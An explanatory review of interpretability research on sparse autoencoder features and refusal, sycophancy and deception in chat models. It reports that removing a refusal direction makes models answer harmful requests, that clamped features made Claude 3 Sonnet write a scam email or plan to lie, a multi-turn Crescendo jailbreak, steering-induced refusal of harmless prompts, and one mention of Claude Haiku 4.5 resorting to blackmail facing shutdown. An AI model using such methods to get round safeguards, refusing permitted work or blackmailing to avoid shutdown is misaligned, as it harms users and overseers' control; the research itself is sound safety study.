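# Sparse autoencoder features and safety-relevant behaviour in chat models: what has and has not been shown

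## What a feature is, and what would show that it causes a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few parts, called features, out of a very long list. In chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, some features are active mostly on requests for weapons or drugs, some on text about lying, and some just before the model declines to answer. Safety researchers hope to use such features to spot harmful requests, make a model refuse more or less often, and find hidden problems before release.

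A feature that merely accompanies refusal may be good enough for detecting a harmful request. Changing or explaining the refusal requires a feature that helps cause it, and showing that a feature does this takes different evidence.

### Activations, layers and the chat template

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for tests, has 12 layers and keeps 768 numbers for each token. Larger models have the same structure.

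The running list for one token is the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions to it. If $x_i$ is the stream at token $i$ when it enters a layer, then

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each token's list separately. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so later layers can use the output of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It then picks a token and repeats the process.

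A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Much of interpretability research is based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. Researchers often look for refusal at the tokens that follow the user's message, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

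### How an SAE splits an activation

Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one tends to take part in many unrelated things. An SAE describes the same activation in other terms. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models and write the two halves of the network as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

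The first half, the encoder, turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$, with one entry per feature. The $W$ and $b$ terms are numbers learned during training, and $\sigma$ is a rule that sets weak entries to zero, so most of $f$ is zero for any given token. In the Gemma SAEs, each feature has its own threshold, and $\sigma$ sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

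The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a short sum. Each active feature contributes $f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is how strongly the feature fires and $d_i$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is its decoder direction.

Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find. Training only adjusts the learned numbers to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the number of active features multiplied by $\lambda$. (Early SAEs penalised the sum of the feature activations instead of their number.) Lowering $\lambda$ makes the copy more accurate, but if it is too low, so many features are active that nobody can read the copy. The Gemma suite includes SAEs with about 16,000 to a million features, with a target of between 10 and 150 active at once.

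An SAE's copy of a model's activations is never exact. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) write $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's copy and $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues measure this error both as the share of the variation in activations that the SAE misses and as how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$.

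Even a tiny reconstruction error doesn't show how much of the activation the features of interest cover. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on activations from GPT-2 small as the model completed sentences with names. The whole SAE recovered 99.7% of the variation in these activations, but the fifteen features clearly connected to particular names recovered only 31%.

The loss also does not measure meaning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many different sparse decompositions can reach a similar loss, so a low loss does not show that a decomposition matches the model's own workings. A single concept can also be spread over several similar features, which researchers call feature splitting. McDougall and colleagues call a unit of the SAE a "latent" to distinguish it from the concepts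 that the model supposedly uses. Most papers call the unit a feature whether or not it matches such a concept.

### What a label describes

A million features are too many for people to name by hand, so the usual procedure is to collect the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and ask a language model for a short description. To score the description, McDougall and colleagues give it to a model with a shuffled set of passages, and the model has to pick out those on which the feature fires. Nobody changes the feature at any stage to see how it affects what the model under study writes, so a label such as "refusal" or "deception" only summarises when the feature fires.

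A feature's effect on the output can be quite different from the text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business competition and, when strengthened, makes words about war more likely. The feature presumably helps with phrases like "trade war", but a label based only on the business passages would not mention war.

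They also tested labels at scale by giving a judge model a label and three sets of generated text, one produced by strengthening the labelled feature and two by strengthening random features. The judge had to pick the set produced by the labelled feature. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2, it chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on top-activating passages, and 56.5% of the time with labels based on the words that a feature's direction promotes. Guessing would give 33%.

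Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in Gemma 2 separately for how well they detect certain words and how well they produce them. Few features scored high on both. One feature in an early layer fired reliably on "primary", but strengthening it had no effect until, at high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over. Another feature, in a late layer, never fired on "hair", yet strengthening it moderately made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Features that detect words well were most common in the early layers, while those that produce words well were most common in the late ones. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Because these scores concern single words, they may miss features that matter to behaviours such as refusal, which is a decision about a whole answer.

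Labels can also be wrong about when a feature fires, at least on text unlike the examples used to write them. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Gemma 3 features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described a meaning. These features failed to fire on Serbian versions of the sentence up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They also failed to fire on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin script. Karne treats the fourfold gap as an upper bound because the selection favoured English and Russian, but this does not affect the comparison between scripts. Someone relying on a "violent content" label would have no warning that the feature may miss such content in another language or script.

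### The refusal direction

Many SAE studies of refusal measure their features against a direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, obtained without any SAE. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and averaged the residual stream over each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

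$$r = \mu_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}.$$

They computed this at every layer and at every template token after the instruction, which gave a large set of candidates. They then tested the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and kept the one that most controlled refusal while changing the model little in other ways.

They used the direction in two ways. To induce refusal they added it to the stream at one layer, $x' = x + r$. To prevent refusal they removed it everywhere:

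$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one and the second term is the part of $x$ that lies along it. Across 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removal led models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests to answer many of them. Addition led them to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous.

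The strength of the effect varied with the model and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In a version of the method that permanently edits the model's weights, harmful answers on a standard test rose to 79% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, they reached 23% with its default system prompt and 80% without it.

Arditi and colleagues say they do not know what the direction means. It might represent refusal, harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two follow-ups from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

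Papers often report the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the refusal direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value shows that strengthening the feature would move the model's activations in a direction known to control refusal. It doesn't show whether the feature ever fires when the model refuses without intervention. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model whose true features are known in advance to show that a decoder direction can match a true feature perfectly even if the encoder fails to fire when that feature is present.

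### Steering, clamping and ablation

Steering means changing a model's activations $x$ along a chosen direction $v$ while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of that direction: $x' = x + \alpha v$. The direction can be the refusal direction, a feature's decoder direction or any other direction. Clamping is a form of steering in which the researcher replaces a feature's activation $f_i$ with a set value $m$, whatever the input. This changes the stream by $(m - f_i)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction.

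Ablation removes a contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. Ablating a feature removes only that feature's own contribution, $f_i d_i$, and changes nothing at tokens where the feature was inactive. Ablating a direction removes everything along it, including what other features and the reconstruction error contribute. It may therefore stop a behaviour that persists after ablating a feature with a similar direction.

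The reconstruction error $\epsilon$ can spoil these experiments. If a researcher edits a feature and replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, $\epsilon$ is lost too, and the model's behaviour may change for that reason alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) controls for this by comparing the edited reconstruction with an unedited one. Researchers can also add the error back after the edit.

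### Kinds of evidence

Studies that tie features to safety-relevant behaviour use seven kinds of evidence:

1. Co-occurrence: the feature fires when the behaviour occurs.
2. Prediction: the feature's activity predicts the behaviour on new data.
3. Sufficiency: raising the feature produces the behaviour.
4. Necessity: removing the feature stops the behaviour.
5. Specificity: the intervention changes that behaviour and little else.
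6. Mediation: the feature carries the effect of an earlier cause, such as a harmful word in the prompt.
7. Comparison: the feature does better than random features and simpler methods.

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability evidence using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence of one type does not establish claims of the next. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

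**Co-occurrence** is easy to measure, and researchers usually start with it to choose candidate features. However, something else may cause both the feature to fire and the behaviour to occur. Harmful requests contain words like "bomb", and a feature for explosives will fire on them whether or not it contributes to the refusal. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many supposed reasoning features are better explained as detectors of telltale words. Steering such a feature can make the model write the telltale word, which can be mistaken for reasoning. The same could happen with a feature for "I'm sorry", particularly in studies that count refusals by searching for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues also counted phrases, so they added a second model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

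Co-occurrence also doesn't reliably identify which features are worth steering. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ranked features by co-occurrence measures and steered with the top 100. They then kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from the next 100, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

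**Prediction** on new data rules out a lucky fit to the first set of prompts, but it does not show that the model uses what the feature detects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which researchers could read the moral framing of a question from a model's activations, yet the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, is the obvious alternative to a feature for detection, and it has the same limitation.

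A successful steering experiment shows **sufficiency**, meaning that changing the feature's strength is enough to change the behaviour under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues compare this to finding a control handle. Without intervention, however, the feature may never drive the behaviour. Clamping can hold a feature at a strength it never reaches on ordinary text, and at high strengths many directions will disturb a model in some way.

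A subtler problem can arise even with moderate changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt but copies in part of its activation from another. Suppose that direction $u$ differs between the two prompts but no later part of the model reads it. Direction $w$ could change the output but has the same value on both prompts, so it normally lies idle. Now patch along the mixture $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$. If the prompts differ by $\Delta$ along $u$, the patch adds

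$$\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,(u + w).$$

Only the $w$ part changes the output. The change looks the same as it would if the researcher had found where the model stores the concept, even though the model was not using $w$. A feature's decoder direction could be a similar mixture of $u$ and $w$ parts.

Makelov and colleagues found real examples of the illusion in GPT-style models and argued that the residual stream is less prone to it than the inside of an MLP. *Whose Effect Is It?* questions how safe the residual stream is from the illusion. In a residual-stream case that Makelov and colleagues had judged sound, swapping one direction cut the model's preference for the right answer by 140.7% (a cut above 100% reverses the preference), while swapping the whole activation cut it by 123.6%. If swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, some of that effect probably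 comes from the intervention itself.

**Necessity** is more directly relevant to normal use, because ablation removes something that the model had put there. Testing features one at a time is slow, so some studies first shortlist them by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each one contributed to an output. A null result from ablation is ambiguous, because other components can compensate for the missing one and several features may carry the same information. Munigety ablated fifteen name features at once, and GPT-2 small still chose the right name in 98% of the sentences, although the features did contribute individually. A positive result shows that the feature mattered on average over the tested prompts, but not that it is the only mechanism or that it will matter in a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal).

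**Specificity** means that an intervention changes refusal without broadly damaging the model. A model that can no longer write coherent text also stops refusing, so researchers check whether it still writes coherently and does well on unrelated tests. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction left scores for general knowledge and arithmetic mostly unchanged but consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Such tests detect only the side effects they measure, and the same feature may behave differently in contexts they leave out.

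**Mediation** means that the input affects the behaviour through the feature. If a harmful word leads to refusal this way, changing the word should change the feature, and holding the feature fixed should block some of the word's effect on the answer. Yeo and colleagues test part of this process by suppressing harm features and checking whether refusal features become inactive, with a random set for comparison. Arditi and colleagues found that a nonsense string that defeats refusal in a small Qwen model also reduces activity along the refusal direction to the level seen for harmless requests, whereas random strings do not. This is consistent with mediation, but it would be stronger evidence if refusals returned when the direction was restored with the string still in place. Even then, the feature could be one of several routes to refusal.

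Comparing a feature with random features shows whether the choice of feature mattered or whether any intervention of the same size would have had the same effect. The SAE itself needs a similar check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of some SAEs at random values and found that classifiers using these SAEs' five best features to detect concepts trailed those using fully trained SAEs by only 3 to 8%.

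Comparing SAE features with simpler methods measures how useful the features are. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, Arad and colleagues raised the score of SAE features at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 by selecting those with a strong effect on output. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08. A feature that scores lower than a prompt may still have a causal role, but the lower score weakens the case for using an SAE to get the effect.

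### An invented example

The model, features and numbers in this example are invented. A chat model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It refuses 92 of the harmful ones and 3 of the harmless ones. Feature A is labelled "weapons and drugs", and feature B is labelled "warnings". The control is a random feature that fires on harmful prompts about as often as feature B.

| Invented data | Feature A | Feature B | Random control |
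|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts on which it fires (of 100) | 95 | 70 | 68 |
| Harmless prompts on which it fires (of 100) | 4 | 10 | 66 |
| Harmless prompts refused with the feature clamped at 5 (normally 3) | 3 | 64 | 5 |
| Harmful prompts refused with the feature ablated (normally 92) | 92 | 55 | 91 |

A is the better detector of harmful prompts. Labelling a prompt harmful whenever A fires is correct for 191 of the 200 prompts, compared with 160 for B. But raising or lowering A does not change how often the model refuses, while raising or lowering B changes it a lot. Researchers who ranked features by co-occurrence would put A first and might mistake it for a refusal feature.

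For example, suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and the later layers produce a refusal whenever the third exceeds 2.5. Feature A's decoder direction is (1, 0, 0) and feature B's is (0, 0.8, 0.6). On a harmless prompt where both features are inactive, clamping A at 5 adds (5, 0, 0), which doesn't change the third number. Clamping B at 5 adds (0, 4, 3), so a third number of 0.5 becomes 3.5 and the model refuses. A still carries information about the topic, which the model may use for something other than refusal.

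B is only part of the mechanism, since 55 refusals remain without it. The ablation result matters because steering alone does not show how much B contributes to the model's ordinary refusals. In the table, B fires at a strength of about 4 on the harmful prompts that activate it, so ablating it takes 2.4 off the third number. If it fired at only 0.2, ablation would take off just 0.12, and the model would still refuse about 92 harmful prompts. B would then contribute almost nothing to ordinary refusals, yet clamping it at 5 would still make the model refuse 64 harmless prompts, because a clamp replaces whatever value the feature had.

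The name features of GPT-2 small showed something like the gap between A and B. Munigety measured how selectively each of ten features fired for its own name in the right grammatical role, and how much ablating it weakened the model's preference for that name. The two most selective features had the two smallest effects, and the correlation over all ten was −0.56, though with so few features that could be chance. Rewording the sentences gave a clearer result. The features fired nearly as strongly as before, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits.

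## Claude 3 Sonnet: the first safety-relevant features in a large chat model

Early work on SAEs used small language models, and Anthropic began with a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized chat model, which customers were using at the time. They found features that fire on text about deception, flattery, bigotry, biological weapons and insecure code, and published examples in which strengthening such a feature changed the model's answers.

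The best-known example was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is unrelated to safety. When the team clamped it at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a version online in May 2024 and later shut it down. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) recalls that people widely shared their conversations with it. Some readers expected steering to work with the safety features too. *Anthropic announces interpretability advances*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers could watch for active bioweapons features and steer with them to control a model.

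### How the team found the features

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and each SAE captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. The SAEs' training text contained no conversations in Claude's chat format.

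Even the largest SAE lacked features for some of the information Sonnet could recall. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Failing to find a feature for a dangerous topic therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. A topic can also have several features. The team's list for the largest SAE includes several for biological weapons and engineered viruses, so suppressing one might leave the others active.

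To find a feature, the team usually gave the model a prompt about the concept and looked at which features fired most strongly, using machine-written labels as a guide. Many of the top features reflected punctuation or particular words, so the team often used several prompts, kept the features that fired on all of them, and discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. To find features related to insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier to feature activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs.

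One search started from the model's output. When asked how to make methamphetamine, Sonnet begins its answer with "I cannot", and the team ranked features by their attribution to the word "cannot". The top-ranked feature fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

The difference between these searches matters because most of the safety features came from searches based on activation, and Templeton and colleagues found that strong activation is a poor guide to influence. On two test prompts, they ablated every active feature one at a time. The effect of ablating a feature had a correlation of only 0.12 with its activation, compared with 0.81 with its attribution. On one prompt, which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the ten features with the largest effects included three of the ten most active and eight of the ten with the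 highest attribution. Two prompts are a small sample, and the team called the basketball one somewhat cherry-picked.

### What happened when they steered

The team clamped one feature at a time, at every token, and added the reconstruction error back. They gave each clamp value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training text. The table lists some safety-related examples.

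| Feature | Clamp value (× maximum) | Change in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a C program with a buffer one byte too small and did not free the memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Hailed a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" as a genius, instead of pointing out that the saying is old |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
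| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for $1,000,000 instead of refusing |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it could not forget a word, instead of pretending to |

The team looked more closely at a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. With the feature clamped at 3 times its maximum, Sonnet invented an error message for a correct program. At −5 times, it ignored a real bug and gave the result that the program would have produced without the bug. It is hard to explain these opposite effects as general disruption of the model. However, clamping at −5 times pushes the feature far below zero, so the result does not show what the model would have done if the feature had been inactive.

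In the table's internal-conflict example, the user asks Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet cannot do this, but by default it claims that it has. The team noticed the feature because it was active just before this false reply, yet strengthening it made Sonnet answer truthfully. Someone who knew only when the feature was active might have taken it for a deception feature and tried to suppress it.

### What hand-picked examples can establish

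Each of these examples shows that an effect exists. Sonnet refused to write the email without the clamp and wrote it with the clamp, which is evidence that clamping the feature's direction at that strength is sufficient to change the answer to that prompt.

The team chose examples that worked and gave no success rates, so clamping the scam feature might overcome refusal on nearly all scam requests or on only a few. They also didn't run the steered model through standard tests, which would have shown whether the clamp changed unrelated answers or made the model less capable.

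The examples also provide little evidence about ordinary use, since every clamp in the table is above the feature's observed range. Templeton and colleagues report that they usually had to go beyond that range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, while steering changes only one. When they clamped features to around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. The methamphetamine result is more relevant to ordinary refusals because the model was unmodified, but it is a gradient-based estimate for one word on one prompt.

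The team made a small comparison with a simpler method. For each of seven features that steered well, they built an alternative direction by taking the model's average activation on one or two examples of the concept and subtracting its average on one or two contrasting examples. The alternative worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. But this was a weak version of the simpler method, with far fewer examples than Arditi and colleagues used for their refusal direction. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that such methods might match or beat features if given more examples.

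They were also cautious about what the existence of the features implied, and distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". A model trained on many stories of betrayal and killer robots can be expected to have features for both. When users asked Sonnet about itself, features for ghosts, entrapment and AI that threatens humanity became active, but the model might use the last of these to explain that its training is meant to make it harmless. The racist outburst came from forcing the model to do something it had been trained to resist. The team said they had shown only that such features might plausibly be useful for safety.

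"Scaling Monosemanticity" also notes that a feature's effects could differ from what its activating text suggests, which could mislead the researchers. As of May 2024, they had seen no evidence of this.

### The first systematic test

Such evidence came five months later in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues. They steered 29 of Sonnet's features, mostly related to social bias and politics, and measured how each affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from BBQ, a standard benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, and others were about opinions on abortion and immigration. They also used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, to check whether steering damaged the model.

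*Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) varied the strength of steering, the "steering factor", from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on the two knowledge tests held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. In an example from the paper's appendix, the model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at factor 5, it used "she" and commented on the history of nursing. At factor 12 it rambled about men in elementary teaching. If these factors are on the same scale as the clamp values in the May paper, the model produced both the scam email and the racist outburst at strengths that also reduced its general ability. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that steering a refusal feature in a much smaller model lowered its benchmark scores.

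Within the safe range, some features had roughly the effects one would expect from their labels. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising one for left-wing ideology reduced it by 47. The most promising feature was one for "multiple perspectives", which at factor 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, and the age-bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. A neutrality feature also lowered bias scores across all nine categories, but slightly reduced accuracy.

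Other results were harder to predict from the features' labels. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10%, although someone reading the label might have expected a decrease. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may have focused so much on gender that they scored as more biased on the benchmark. The same change raised the age-bias score by 13%, even though the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age.

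Most surprisingly, the anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it did not appear to fire on text about immigration. One of the 29 features does fire on the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers, but it changed that share by only 3.9 points over the same range of factors. A developer who picked a feature by its label would have chosen the immigration feature and might not have thought to test the anti-abortion one.

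These off-target effects may not be the SAE's fault. The team also tried short written instructions, and telling the model to take various positions on abortion moved the share of anti-immigration answers between 16% and 51%. Opinions on the two subjects tend to go together in politics, and presumably in the model's training text, so even a precise intervention on one might affect the other. This explanation works less well for gender and age. The instructions also affected immigration answers far more than the immigration feature did. Telling the model to take different positions on immigration moved the anti-immigration share between 4% and 55%.

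The team sampled only ten answers per question, which made small changes hard to distinguish from noise. They steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so a feature may have altered how the model understood the question. The 29 features included a few with little apparent connection to bias, such as one for Asian food, but no randomly chosen ones as a control. These limits don't undermine the team's main lesson. They had selected features by the text that activates them, and there was no inherent reason for that text to match how the features affect an answer.

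### Why similar labels can hide different effects

Since 2024, SAE features have gone from a hoped-for means of controlling models to one of several tools for investigating them. Anthropic has used them in audits, and its researchers still described them as valuable in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. The mismatch between features' labels and their effects has persisted. Even the few Gemma 2 features that Arad and colleagues found to be good at both detecting and producing words could have unintended effects. Strengthening one for "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by using gradients from the model's output, as well as activations, to choose features.

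Goel, Kauvar and Turner looked into the cause in preliminary work published in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Two of these features fired on the word "green", had similar top-activating passages and promoted similar words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature left the answer as "Green", while suppressing the second changed it to "Red". The first feature did matter when they asked for green's hex value, the code for the colour on web pages. It fed into later features for writing such codes, while the second fed into features for naming colours. A feature's effect thus depends on which later parts of the model use it and on whether answering the question involves those parts.

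They then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the top-activating passages. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. The researchers had chosen the groups to be confusing, so labels may do better elsewhere, but investigators often have to choose between features that look alike. For example, only one of several features related to desperation made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test where it faced being shut down.

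Side effects may be easier to predict than the main effect. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature pushed the output in a consistent direction across contexts and how much it disturbed other features. Statistics available before steering, such as how many other decoder directions lie close to the feature's own, predicted both measures better than how often or how strongly the feature fires, though the best predictors differed between models. Choosing features by these predictions made steering more consistent and less disruptive to other features in GPT-2 small, but only more consistent in Pythia 70M and only less disruptive in Llama 3.1 8B. Duan ran these tests on Wikipedia text and did not measure refusal or other chat behaviour.

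## Phi-3 Mini: making a model refuse more by amplifying one feature

O'Brien and colleagues, from Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI, measured how often steering made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, refuse dangerous requests. Neither of the Claude studies measured this. They found a feature that was active while the model refused a request, clamped it at a high value, and counted refusals on standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The model refused many more of the harmful prompts, but also many more of the harmless ones, and its scores for general knowledge and arithmetic fell.

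Despite extensive safety training, Phi-3 Mini answered about 40% of the harmful prompts in Wild Guard, a test set that presents many requests as role play or hypothetical exercises. Steering might prevent such failures without retraining, and a developer could adjust the clamp for each use.

### Choosing the feature

The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after layer six, where loss was much lower than at the other layers they tried. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features on each token. Unlike the Sonnet SAEs, it was trained partly on chat data. Conversations, jailbreaks and toxic text made up about 14% of its training examples, and the team put every example into Phi-3 Mini's chat template.

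The team used a single prompt to find candidate features, "Write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail." Phi-3 Mini refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The team then clamped each of these features at 12 on 250 prompts from Wild Guard. The 12 is the activation itself, whereas the Sonnet team gave clamp values as multiples of a feature's maximum activation.

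Most of the 52 features did not make the model refuse more when amplified, although all of them had been active during a refusal. Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused 57.5% of the harmful prompts. Amplifying any one of 39 features lowered this rate, and amplifying any one of four others raised it by only half a percentage point.

The strongest feature, Feature 22373, raised the refusal rate on the harmful prompts to 97%, and the team used it for their main experiments. But it also raised the rate on the harmless prompts from 6% to 65%. The second-strongest, Feature 20528, was more precise, with the model refusing 84% of the harmful prompts and only 18% of the harmless ones.

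The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the main results, which may make those results look slightly better than they should, but the effect is too large for this overlap to explain.

### More refusals of both kinds

The main experiments compared two clamp values with a system prompt and with attention steering. The system prompt told the model to be responsible and to refuse users who keep rephrasing a request. Attention steering made some of the model's attention heads give more weight to that prompt. Besides Wild Guard, the team used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process.

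| Result (%) | No steering | System prompt | Attention steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmful prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 56.4 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 55.2 | 71.5 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
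| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

On Wild Guard, clamping the feature at 10 raised refusals of harmful prompts by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless prompts by 35. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added another 5 points for harmful prompts and 28 for harmless ones. Clamping the feature seems to make the model more likely to refuse in general, without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

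The system prompt barely affected the knowledge and maths scores, but it raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts by only 11 points. On the harmless XSTest questions, it caused more over-refusal than the feature did at either clamp value. The team tried only one system prompt, and a better-worded one might have done better. They also did not test the most obvious alternative inside the model, the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Their results therefore don't show that an SAE was needed to get this effect.

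The team also ran Crescendo, an attack in which another model starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful one over up to ten turns. Across five topics, the attack succeeded in 56% of conversations without steering, 43% with the feature at 10 and 33% with it at 12. The system prompt reduced the rate to 29%. But in the team's separate tests of attention steering, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with what appears to be the same system prompt. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such differences to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. Because results vary so much between runs, the Crescendo tests don't show which method works best.

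### Why the benchmark scores fell

The steered model scored lower on the benchmarks because it gave more wrong answers. Refusals would also have been marked wrong, but O'Brien and colleagues looked for them in the model's benchmark answers and found none. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the steered model chose option C far more often than the unsteered model did. One GSM8K problem describes a building with 15 floors of 8 flats, three-quarters of them occupied, and asks how many are empty. The steered model answered 270, although the building has only 120 flats.

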